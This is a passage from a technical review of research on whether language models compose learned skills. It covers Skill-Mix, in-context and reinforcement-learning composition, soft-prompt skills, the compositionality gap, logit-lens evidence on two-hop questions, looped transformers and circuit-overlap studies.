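Practising single skills nearly doubled the success rate on one skill (k = 1) but barely changed it on three combined (k = 3). A model that succeeded on 87% of single skills would succeed on about 66% of triples if it failed on each skill independently, but it succeeded on only 5%. Training on texts that combined skills closed much of the gap, although the model had never practised combining the skills in the test. Mistral's success rate at k = 3 rose from 8% to 49%.

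The gains extended to combinations of more skills than any training text contained, but they shrank quickly as the number of skills (k) rose. When the test drew on all 101 skills, success rose from 1% to 15% at k = 4 and from 0% to 6% at k = 5. Texts with more skills were also more efficient training data, since about 8,000 texts, 2,000 of them with three skills, worked better than about 10,000 with one or two.

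Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models acquired a "meta-skill" for combining skills in general. The single-skill row supports this conclusion, because models could also learn the format and grading criteria from those texts, yet training on them didn't help at k = 3. But the meta-skill could be quite specific to the test. Answers are limited to k − 1 sentences, so an answer with three skills has to fit two of them into one sentence, and a model can learn to do this from examples without getting better at combining skills elsewhere. Bias in the GPT-4 grader toward GPT-4's own style is a less likely explanation, since the researchers confirmed their findings with Claude 3 Opus as the grader.

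### Showing the parts in the prompt

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks, sometimes with a few examples of the two combined, and then set a new combined question. One simple task, marked by *, replaced each word with its opposite. Another, marked by #, swapped two words. The right answer to "* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor". The models could already give opposites, but they had to learn the meaning of the symbols from the prompt.

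The researchers tested 12 open models, from the first Llama models to Llama 3.3 and two distilled versions of DeepSeek, on nine combined tasks. They varied the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30 and averaged the results over four random orders. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy, for instance, fell 7.5% as the number of simple-task examples rose from 2 to 30.

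In many of the wrong answers, the models did only one of the two tasks, for example giving the opposites without swapping them. As the researchers added examples of one simple task, the models performed that task alone more often. They seem to have matched the question to examples that looked similar, mainly by the symbols, without treating the two symbols as instructions for two operations. If so, more examples of a simple task gave the models more chances to choose the wrong match.

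Writing out the intermediate result in the examples did not reliably fix this, because the models could still assign a skill to the wrong step. Rewriting the simple examples as combined examples, with special symbols marking the missing steps, did improve performance. The models could evidently combine these operations better than their ordinary answers showed, but needed help matching each example to its step.

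### Building f(g(x)) by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Sceptics argue that this only makes a model more likely to use strategies it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argued that reinforcement learning can also create new skills out of old ones.

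Yuan and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of characters, so that the model could not have met the answers in its earlier training. They first taught the model the individual functions through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on individual functions then made the model excellent at those functions but did not enable it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on simple compositions enabled it to handle pairs it hadn't practised, and also chains of more than two functions, which were absent from this stage of training. The ability carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

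In other experiments, too, practising the parts was not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. The exceptions involved conceptually similar skills that the model had practised thoroughly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills transferred poorly to combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

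*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studied a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, that had to combine facts stored in its parameters with new facts in the prompt. When fine-tuned on each ability separately, it scored far below a model fine-tuned directly on the combined task, which reached 90.26% on familiar kinds of question. Reinforcement learning then helped the model generalise, but only if it already had both abilities, which fits Yuan and colleagues' account.

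*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as "in tension with" that of Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain together several small calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and the model must use each result in the next step. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but no improvement when fine-tuning had covered only the individual calculations. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not create it from nothing.

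The difficulty of the practice problems may explain part of the conflict. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. A model that has never composed anything may occasionally solve a two-function problem, but it is much less likely to complete a chain of five parts. Yuan and colleagues began with simple compositions, while *Select and Improve* started with the longer chains.

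Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also find that the decisive step comes before reinforcement learning. They trained four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to combine basic operations into short programs. The models learned to compose from a handful of fine-tuning examples that could not be solved by a shortcut, but not from ten times as much data that allowed shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. If this result holds more widely, the number of training examples matters less than whether they force a model to compose.

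Reinforcement learning did extend composition to greater depth in other work. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three in models of four sizes:

| Model size (parameters) | Practice on single problems | Practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
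| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models had already been through extensive training, so the result doesn't settle where their first ability to compose came from.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what a model learns in the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree and treated every branch as a subtask. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with, and trees of new shapes, which suggests that it reused subtasks. But it learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained weak on trees that were heavier on the right, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 2)). A model that writes from left to right has to commit to the 50 before it writes the rest,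 which may be why these trees are harder than others of the same depth.

### Teaching the parts separately

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the starkest failures to combine skills. Chess programs often store a position in FEN, a compact line of letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The researchers wanted a model to update a FEN position after a move by converting it to an 8 × 8 diagram, making the move there and converting the result back. They divided the work into skills, including the two conversions and making a move on the diagram, and trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of these three but never showed it the whole procedure.

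The model produced exactly the right position in 0.3% of cases when it had learned the three skills from the same chess positions, and in 0.4% when it had learned them from different ones. A model trained on the whole procedure scored 91.2%. The failing models got about 64% of the board's ranks (rows) right, which doesn't indicate partial success. A move changes at most two of the eight ranks, so a model that copied the original position would get at least 75%.

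The task included written reasoning, so the models had room to carry out all three steps. Before this training, Qwen3-8B often drew a diagram unprompted when choosing a move from a FEN position. The fine-tuning may have taught it three separate exercises, each with its own kind of question and answer, and weakened its habit of moving between them. In a related experiment, the researchers trained the model to make moves in FEN and on diagrams without any examples of the combined procedure, and it scored 1.6%. Adding 50,000 examples of that procedure raised the score to 91.7%.

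Researchers can teach a model a skill without changing its parameters by training a soft prompt, a short block of vectors inserted into the input as if they were words. Training adjusts only these vectors until the model performs some task. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, proposed using soft prompts as new words for new skills. They trained each one on examples that mixed its skill with others the model already had, hoping it would learn the skill and not one particular task.

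Some ordinary words already seem to work this way. Berthon and colleagues had several models perform logical operations on three-bit sequences after seeing three examples. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the operation did. Adding "XNOR", a word about 15 times rarer, did not help. The researchers also report that their trained blocks combined with skills outside their training examples, and that independently trained blocks worked together, both on digit sequences and on Skill-Mix.

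*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested the same idea under stricter conditions and found mostly failure. Its digit skills are simple operations on eight-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that into 66747328. The researchers trained a block of 20 vectors for each of six skills, repeated the training three times with different examples, and tested 27 ordered pairs on four models. They also trained skills for editing records, such as abbreviating a name or doubling a total. In one condition, the model received both blocks and had to give the final result in a single call. In the other, it applied the first skill in one call, then applied the second skill to its answer in another call.

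| Task and model | Both skills in one call | One skill per call |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 7B digit model's low score with two calls comes mainly from one skill that it failed to learn in one of the three training runs. Model size made no obvious difference to performance with one call.

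Part of the conflict with Berthon and colleagues comes from averaging. *When Skills Fail to Compose* followed the earlier method on the same model and found accuracy between 12.5% and 13.6% with the two skills in one order, and between 44.0% and 89.8% in the other. An average over both orders falls within the range Berthon and colleagues reported. The earlier success was therefore real, but it depended heavily on which skill came first.

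The new skills also worked well with operations that had accompanied them in training, reaching a median accuracy of 100% in either order. To learn what made them compatible, the researchers retrained each skill next to the fixed blocks of other new skills. Median accuracy on these pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3% on the two smaller Qwen models. The researchers then replaced the partner blocks with others trained independently for the same operations. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had apparently adapted to particular blocks rather than to the operations those blocks performed. The researchers planned this test only after seeing earlier results, so it deserves a little more caution than the main comparison.

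### What could reconcile the results

Some of the failures occur because the model doesn't recognise that it should combine skills. Yu and colleagues list every required skill in the prompt, while Liu and colleagues leave the model to infer the structure from symbols. The chess models may have treated the whole task as one of the exercises they had learned. But recognition can't be the only problem, because the models in the soft-prompt experiments still failed when the researchers supplied the right skills in the right order.

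Written procedures helped in some of those cases. When the researchers replaced the learned blocks with documents that explained each record-editing skill with examples, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different parts of the record. It still did worse in one call than in two on all six pairs where the order of the edits affected the result. The documents supply information that the blocks may lack, so this comparison doesn't show that text is an inherently better format.

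Being able to write out intermediate steps matters more when one operation depends on another. With two calls, the first result became text, so the second skill received its input in the same form as when it was used alone. With one call, the model had to produce the final digits directly, so any intermediate result had to pass between layers. Two calls also allowed more computation, and the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of having the result in writing. Being able to write out steps does not guarantee success, since the chess models could write out their reasoning but did not put the steps together. In the two-call condition, the researchers did this for the model.

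The evidence most consistently supports training the skills together. This separates success from failure in the chess work, in *Select and Improve*, and between familiar and unfamiliar soft-prompt partners. Zhao and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues, report that practice with some combinations helps with others, but the soft prompts showed almost no such transfer. After additional training to repair failing pairs in one skill library for the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was 90.4% on the pairs used for the repair and 10.4% when the first skill was new.

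One possible reason is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change the whole network, so the network can learn a general way to pass on results, while training a soft prompt changes only the prompt's 20 vectors. But the models and tasks also differ in many other ways, and no experiment here isolates this factor. Some models can compose skills they have never seen combined after some kinds of training, but having each skill separately is not enough.

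### What outputs cannot show about mechanism

Even a perfect score on g(f(x)) would not show that a model applies f and then g. Suppose f moves the first of eight digits to the end and g swaps neighbouring digits. Together they amount to one fixed rearrangement, in which the third digit comes first, the second stays second, the fifth comes third, and so on. A network could learn this rearrangement directly and never represent the shifted string.

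Written steps reveal more, though not as much as they seem to. If a model writes f(x) and then g(f(x)), it can start the second step from the written result, as if answering a separate question. It could then reuse the same part of the network to apply g in both cases, without the second copy in later layers that a silent two-step answer might need. But the final answer might not depend on the written result, and an evaluator who sees only the text can't tell whether it does.

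Failures are just as ambiguous. The soft-prompt models could perform both operations, so the necessary parts were available in some form. The second operation may have received the intermediate result in a form it could not use, or the two blocks may have disrupted each other before any intermediate result existed. The wrong digit answers matched the output of the second skill alone more often than that of the first alone, but most matched neither. The researchers therefore copied internal activity from successful runs into failing ones, which raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. They found no shared cause of the failures with this or their other interventions.

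## Whether two-step questions are answered in two steps

Language models often fail a two-step question even when they can answer each step separately. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and general knowledge. The gap limits how freely a model can be reusing its parts. Suppose one part finds a film's director and another finds a person's birth year. If the first could always pass its result to the second, a model that got both steps right should also get the director's birth year right.

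### The compositionality gap

Among the examples where a model correctly gives f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x), the gap is the share where it fails to give g(f(x)) from x alone. For example, suppose a model can name the director of 50 films and can give each director's birth year from the director's name. If it gives the correct birth year from the film alone for only 30 of them, the gap is 40%.

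Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether language models answer two-step questions in two steps, using four tasks with 100 examples each. The tasks were to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country that contains a park, and give the birth year of a book's author.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
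| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. The two reasoning models could write out intermediate steps before answering, which may explain their smaller gaps. OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to confirm this. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's most capable models.

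Small recent models are still much better at answering individual steps than at combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with between one and two billion parameters correctly answered almost all the individual steps in a set of 20 chains, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country, as if the model had stopped after the first step.

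Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts probably explain part of the gap in their data. The prompts gave each model ten inputs with their outputs but never named the task, so a model that saw film titles paired with years had to infer that the director mattered. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion Llama came much closer to closing it. A clear gap remained overall, so recognising the task is not the only difficulty.

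The gap also varied by task, from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Across tasks, how often this model got both steps right had no linear relationship with how often it also got the combination right (r² = 0.00, where r² is the share of the variation in one rate that a straight-line fit to the other explains). One would expect at least some relationship if the model used the same parts for combined questions as for single ones.

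### Reading hidden states as words

A model with a gap may never produce the intermediate value, or it may produce it but fail to use it. The logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, can help tell these cases apart.

At the end of a transformer, the network compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's score. The logit lens makes the same comparison earlier, with the residual stream as it stands after some middle layer ℓ:

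score of token t at layer ℓ = u(t) · norm(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream vector, norm is the rescaling the network applies before its output, and u(t) is the stored vector for the token. If "authentic" has the highest score halfway through a run that ends in "auténtico", the stream at that point contains something close to the English word, even though the model never outputs it. The method works to the extent that middle layers already use the format of the output.

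Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for f(x) in this way at every layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and at every token position from the input word or title onwards. They recorded the reciprocal rank of f(x), which is 1 if f(x) has the highest score of all tokens, 0.5 if it has the second highest and 0.1 if the tenth. They used the highest value across all these layers and positions as their indicator of a compositional mechanism. Some tasks can also be done in the other order (translate first, then find the opposite), so they counted that intermediate value as well. Only 12 tasks had enough correctly answered questions to include.

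By this measure, the antonym task looked compositional, while the film task, which asks for the birth year of a film's director (for example, *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942), looked direct. Even nearly identical tasks can differ in this way. When the model added a number and doubled the result, whether the intermediate sum was readable depended on whether the number was 10 or 100.

The indicator was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of individual examples, and for between 77% and 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret these two peaks as two mechanisms. But the scale exaggerates the separation. The middle range contains only ranks three to ten, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so even a smooth spread of ranks would leave it fairly empty. The peak at 0.5 and above is more informative, because a word unrelated to the computation would rarely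 be among the two highest-scoring tokens.

Answers were only slightly more accurate on tasks where the intermediate value was more readable (r² = 0.22). The intermediate value was also readable for many wrong answers. A direct mechanism therefore seems to work about as well as a compositional one on these tasks, most of which involve well-known facts or common words. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether the compositional mechanism works better on unfamiliar combinations, where one would expect it to have an advantage.

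The geometry of the model's vectors predicted the mechanism much better. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed shift that, when added to the vector for any input x, gives approximately the output vector for g(f(x)). They fitted the shift on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better a single shift fitted a task, the less readable the intermediate value was (r² = 0.65, and 0.66 on average in the other models). This suggests that a model tends to skip the intermediate step when a single shift already approximates the whole task.

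The correlation is based on only 12 tasks, three of which are the antonym task with different target languages. The fit may also partly measure how similar a task's answers are to one another. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a shift from film titles to the general region of years would fit quite well without selecting the right year. If so, the correlation would support only the weaker claim that models skip the intermediate value when the possible answers are alike.

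### What copying activity adds

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a readable value affects the answer by copying activity between tasks that share a first step. For example, one can take activity containing "practical" from a run that finds the German for the opposite of "philosophical" and insert it into a run that finds the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus". If the Spanish run uses the inserted value, its answer should move from "auténtico" towards "práctico".

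On average, inserting the value raised the answer that would follow from it, though not by much. On the paper's measure, that answer rose by 0.20, while the original answer fell by 0.95. The German answer from the other run rose by 0.24. Most of the effect was therefore to remove the original answer, which could happen just because the insertion damaged the model's computation. The rise of 0.20 still matters for the question of reuse, because different tasks must be able to use a shared subroutine's output, and the rise means that the Spanish task could use an opposite that the model had worked out for the German one.

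The same intervention had smaller effects on questions about the chief executive or headquarters of a product's maker. These effects were larger when the intermediate value was readable. In arithmetic, the answer changed mainly to the final answer of the run that supplied the copied activity. That activity may have contained only the final answer, so the arithmetic results do not support a shared intermediate step.

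The rise in the German answer has two possible explanations. The copied activity may already have contained the German word, or it may have contained a function vector, a vector that carries a task from one prompt to another. Inserting a function vector for German translation would make the model translate into German even if the prompt asked for Spanish.

If tasks exist as vectors, adding two of the vectors might compose some pairs of tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick list the 2024 work of Todd and colleagues on function vectors among the proposals for triggering combinations of functions that a model has already learned. Addition can't be a general method, though, because a sum is the same in either order. Adding 100 to 922 and then doubling gives 2044, while doubling first gives 1944, so the summed vector could trigger at most one of these tasks. Addition would work better for opposites and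 translation, where the order makes little difference. Even then, a correct answer would show only that the model can respond to two task signals at once, which it could do by a direct mechanism.

### Why a missing value may still be there

The logit lens can miss a value that the network stores in a different format. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Hopping Too Late* with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used a method called Patchscopes, copying the hidden state at "Imagine" into a second prompt to make the model describe what the state represented. In early layers, this often produced John Lennon even though his name was not among the logit lens's highest-scoring tokens.

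Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and generally found the same split between tasks. This makes it less likely that the film result is a quirk of the logit lens. But both methods look for a single token, and they represented each value by its first token. For Martin Scorsese that is probably "Martin", a name he shares with many others. A network could represent the director by his films, nationality and generation without making his first name readable.

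The copying experiment does not settle the film case either, because it needs two tasks with the same first step, and no other task in the set starts by finding a director. For examples without a readable intermediate value, the researchers also inserted the activity at a layer and position they had chosen using examples with a readable value. If the model handles the value elsewhere in those examples, the intervention would miss it.

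The prompts also differed. Biran and colleagues named both steps in the question, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick deliberately left them out to avoid pushing the model towards a compositional mechanism. A model that goes straight from *Cape Fear* to 1942 after ten examples might well retrieve Scorsese when asked for the birth year of the film's director. The film result is therefore rather weak evidence that no intermediate value exists, though it is good evidence that a model's internal processing can differ greatly between two correct answers of the same form.

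### Why the second step may need its own copy

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so even a model that takes both steps may need a second copy of a fact in its later layers. If only the early layers store the fact that John Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono, those layers may already have run by the time the model works out that Lennon performed "Imagine".

Biran and colleagues found that the answer to the first step tends to appear in earlier layers than the final answer, which makes it plausible that models work in two steps. They built 82,020 two-step questions from the database Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the first name or the first relation, because the model might be using a shortcut. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, for questions it answered correctly, the answer to the first step first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer at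 layer 16.9, at the last token. Across six models, their method found the answer to the first step in 41% to 78% of cases, including many in which the final answer was wrong.

Researchers tested whether the later layers lacked the necessary facts by taking a hidden state from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier one in the same prompt, and letting the model continue. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had failed despite getting both steps right.

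Those rates are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. Back-patching gives the model extra computation as well as a second chance to use its early layers, so a repair doesn't show that missing facts caused the failure. The evidence is mixed on the title's suggestion that failures happen because the first step finishes too late. In four of the six models, the intermediate value appeared at a later layer when the model failed than when it succeeded, by at most three layers on average.

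Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly which facts the model was trained on and in what form. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts linking them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on many two-step questions that used 95% of those facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-step question during training.

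The transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions built from the 95%. With roughly 50 times as much training, it correctly answered almost all of them. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions built from the remaining 5%, its accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

Activation patching and the logit lens suggested that the network at first mostly linked each whole question directly to its answer. After grokking, they showed that its lower layers found the intermediate entity and its upper layers used it to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to how much the network has to store. In one of their setups, memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step answers, while the two-step solution needs at most two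 copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. In the long run, training favours the solution that requires less storage, and it does so sooner when the data contains more two-step questions per fact.

This solution is compositional, but its second step does not reuse the first step's store of facts. The upper layers contain a second copy of the facts that training questions required as a second step. No training question required the held-out facts as a second step, so the network stored them only in its lower layers.

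In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the second step is the obstacle. They used the same kind of data but held out the first fact, the second fact or both. A standard transformer learned to handle an unfamiliar first fact, but its accuracy stayed near chance whenever it had seen the second fact only by itself.

They also found that the network shared some computation between questions. In questions the network answered correctly, they replaced the intermediate entity's hidden state with the state for the same entity from a different fact. In the Dallas question, this would mean replacing the "Texas" reached from Dallas with the "Texas" reached from Houston. The replacement usually led to a wrong answer early in training, but later it usually left the answer correct, as the network got better at answering new questions. The network had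 learned a common format for each intermediate entity, so a single lookup in the upper layers could complete the second step after many different first steps.

Zhang and colleagues give a more specific reason why this lookup fails for held-out facts. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers produce the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Training on single facts therefore never teaches the upper layers to look facts up. To test this, they continued training only the upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as pairs of hidden states. They added no two-step questions, yet accuracy improved substantially on the questions the network had been failing.

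*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that had to retrieve facts about individuals from a set of 100,000 invented people. For a held-out group, the models almost always failed questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", even when they could name the friend and give that friend's birthday.

The limit applies only when one lookup depends on the result of another. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them afterwards, so one store of facts was enough, and the model generalised to held-out facts. Ordinary transformers can therefore use the same stored knowledge twice in one question if both uses can happen at the same depth.

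### Models that run the same layers again

A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of the facts because it passes the text through the same layers several times, so facts used in the first pass are available again in the second. When Wang and colleagues made the first four and last four layers of their transformer share parameters, it learned to answer questions built from held-out facts, although much more slowly than questions built from familiar ones.

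Zhang and colleagues did the same and got the results below. "Held out" means the model saw the fact by itself in training, but never in a two-step question. The last column uses natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata.

| Which facts were held out | Standard model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First only | Well above chance | 97% | 98% |
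| Second only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Sharing also changed how the network represented intermediate results. In the standard model, the state for an entity as an intermediate result in the fifth layer had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the state for the same entity as an input in the first layer (1 means that two vectors point the same way). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81, so the second pass could process an entity that the network had worked out much as it would process one named in the question.

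Reusing the same layers helps a model answer two-step questions even when it performs no extra computation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer model that ran twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which performs the same amount of computation. The ordinary model found the intermediate entity even for held-out facts, but its final accuracy on those questions never rose above zero. The looped model first memorised its training questions, then generalised to new questions about familiar facts, and eventually learned to answer the questions about held-out facts too.

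Kohli and colleagues' looped models could also answer longer chains than those they were trained on when run for more passes. A model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 16 steps could answer chains of up to 24. Beyond a certain number of passes, its confidence in the right answer started to fall, so it hadn't learned a procedure it could repeat indefinitely.

A model with access to the facts may still fail to answer two-step questions about them. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two-step questions about only one of two separate sets of entities. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that set but only 8.3% about the other, far below the results of Zhang and colleagues. Fu, Guo and colleagues used a harder test, because none of the entities in the second set had appeared in a two-step question during training. They also used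 two practice questions per fact, compared with about seven in the other experiments, and Wang and colleagues had found that this ratio affects how quickly a model generalises.

After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost 1 for both sets, so the failures did not come from the first step. But the hidden state as a whole had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the input vector that the model receives when the same entity appears in a question. When Fu and colleagues took the most likely token after the first pass and mixed its input vector into the hidden state in roughly equal parts, accuracy on both sets rose to nearly 100% without further training.

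This result shows that being able to read a value from a model tells us little about reuse. The model had found the right entity, and the layers that held the second fact were about to run again, but it usually couldn't retrieve the fact because the entity reached those layers in the wrong form. The *DiscoLoop* architecture builds the correction into the model by passing on both the hidden state and a version of its most likely tokens.

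One pass through the shared layers does not have to correspond to one step of the question. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each pass updates every position in the text at once, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) investigates whether the same layers repeat one computation or switch between several. In Fu and colleagues' model, the steps did seem to correspond to the passes. The model correctly answered only 8.8% of the two-step questions in its training set after one pass, and 100% after two.

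## Circuits compared across tasks

A looped transformer reuses its layers by design, but an ordinary transformer reuses a part only if training happened to produce one that suits several tasks. To look for such reuse, researchers identify a circuit for each task and compare the circuits. However, two circuits can share many parts that do different jobs in each, and the amount they share depends heavily on what counts as a part.

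### Small models whose tasks have known parts

Researchers know which steps two artificial tasks share because they designed the tasks, whereas nobody can list the shared steps of natural tasks in advance. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for functional modules by learning masks over a network's weights. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick also pruned networks in *Break It Down* (2023), and reported evidence for what they called structural compositionality. Mondorf and colleagues applied masks to activations instead of weights and compared the circuits for ten operations in a single model.

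That model has about 58 million parameters, with six encoder layers that process the input and six decoder layers that write the output. It learned to edit strings of symbols. Six of the operations take one string:

- copy returns the string unchanged
- echo repeats its last symbol
- repeat writes the whole string twice
- reverse writes it backwards
- swap exchanges the first and last symbols
- shift moves the first symbol to the end

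The other four operations take two strings and join them, in either order, or drop one. The training data included both single operations and chains of them, and some operations can stand in for others (copying twice is the same as repeating), so the model had many opportunities to share parts between operations. It was over 95% accurate on the one-string operations and between 83% and 99% accurate on the two-string ones.

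To find the circuit for an operation, the researchers froze the model and trained a mask with one entry for every number that an attention or MLP module outputs. An entry of 1 leaves the number alone, and an entry of 0 replaces it with its average over examples of that operation. Training minimised the following quantity:

mismatch with the full model's output + λ × number of activations kept

The first term rewards faithfulness, and the second rewards small circuits. The entries start out as fractions, and a function that grows steeper during training pushes each to 0 or 1. As a check, the researchers converted four hand-written programs into transformer weights, and their method recovered exactly the neurons those programs used.

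Each of the ten circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on its own operation, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then tried each circuit on the other operations. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do their tasks. The copy circuit was also the smallest of the ten and was mostly contained in the others. One would expect both results if the model had a copying subroutine that other operations add to.

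These scores can be misleading because many of the operations produce similar outputs. Swapping changes only two symbols, so a circuit that copies the input gets most of the string right. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 on the symbols where the two operations differ.

The overlap between circuits is also hard to interpret. Mondorf and colleagues divided the number of activations that two circuits share by the number that occur in either. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. But the circuits are large, with the largest keeping 39% of the model's activations, and two random selections of 30% each would score about 0.18. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse than the remaining circuits on other operations. So even in a model with known tasks, more overlap did not mean that one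 circuit could perform another's operation.

The most direct test of reuse was to merge two circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. The merged swap and reverse circuits reached 33% accuracy on shift, higher than either achieved alone. But merging the swap circuit into the reverse circuit also lowered accuracy on the reverse task from 96% to 45%.

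Mondorf and colleagues see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that a merged circuit contains more of the original model, which can already perform echo. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the 78% depends on the reverse circuit in particular. The loss on reverse does suggest that the choice of added activations matters, not only their number.

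*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces a circuit head by head in a transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. Every prompt defines new symbols and a new function. For example, a prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" gives "pink red". The model has to infer that S swaps its two arguments and apply this to "B S A", which gives "red blue". It was 98% accurate on combinations of definitions that had not occurred in training.

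The heads solve this by passing positions to one another. One head marks the A in the definitions as the third item in the question, and a second passes this mark on to "red". Other heads trace "pink", the first colour in the worked example, to the third item in "A S D". When the model starts its answer, another head copies this "third" position, and the output head selects "red", the colour with the same mark. Removing the first of these heads, along with a similar one, erased the position from the heads that depend on it.

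These heads pass on an intermediate value in a form that later heads can use, and do so for whatever symbols a prompt defines. The model learned only this task, so studying it can't show whether a second task would have used the same heads.

### Induction heads and copying in GPT-2

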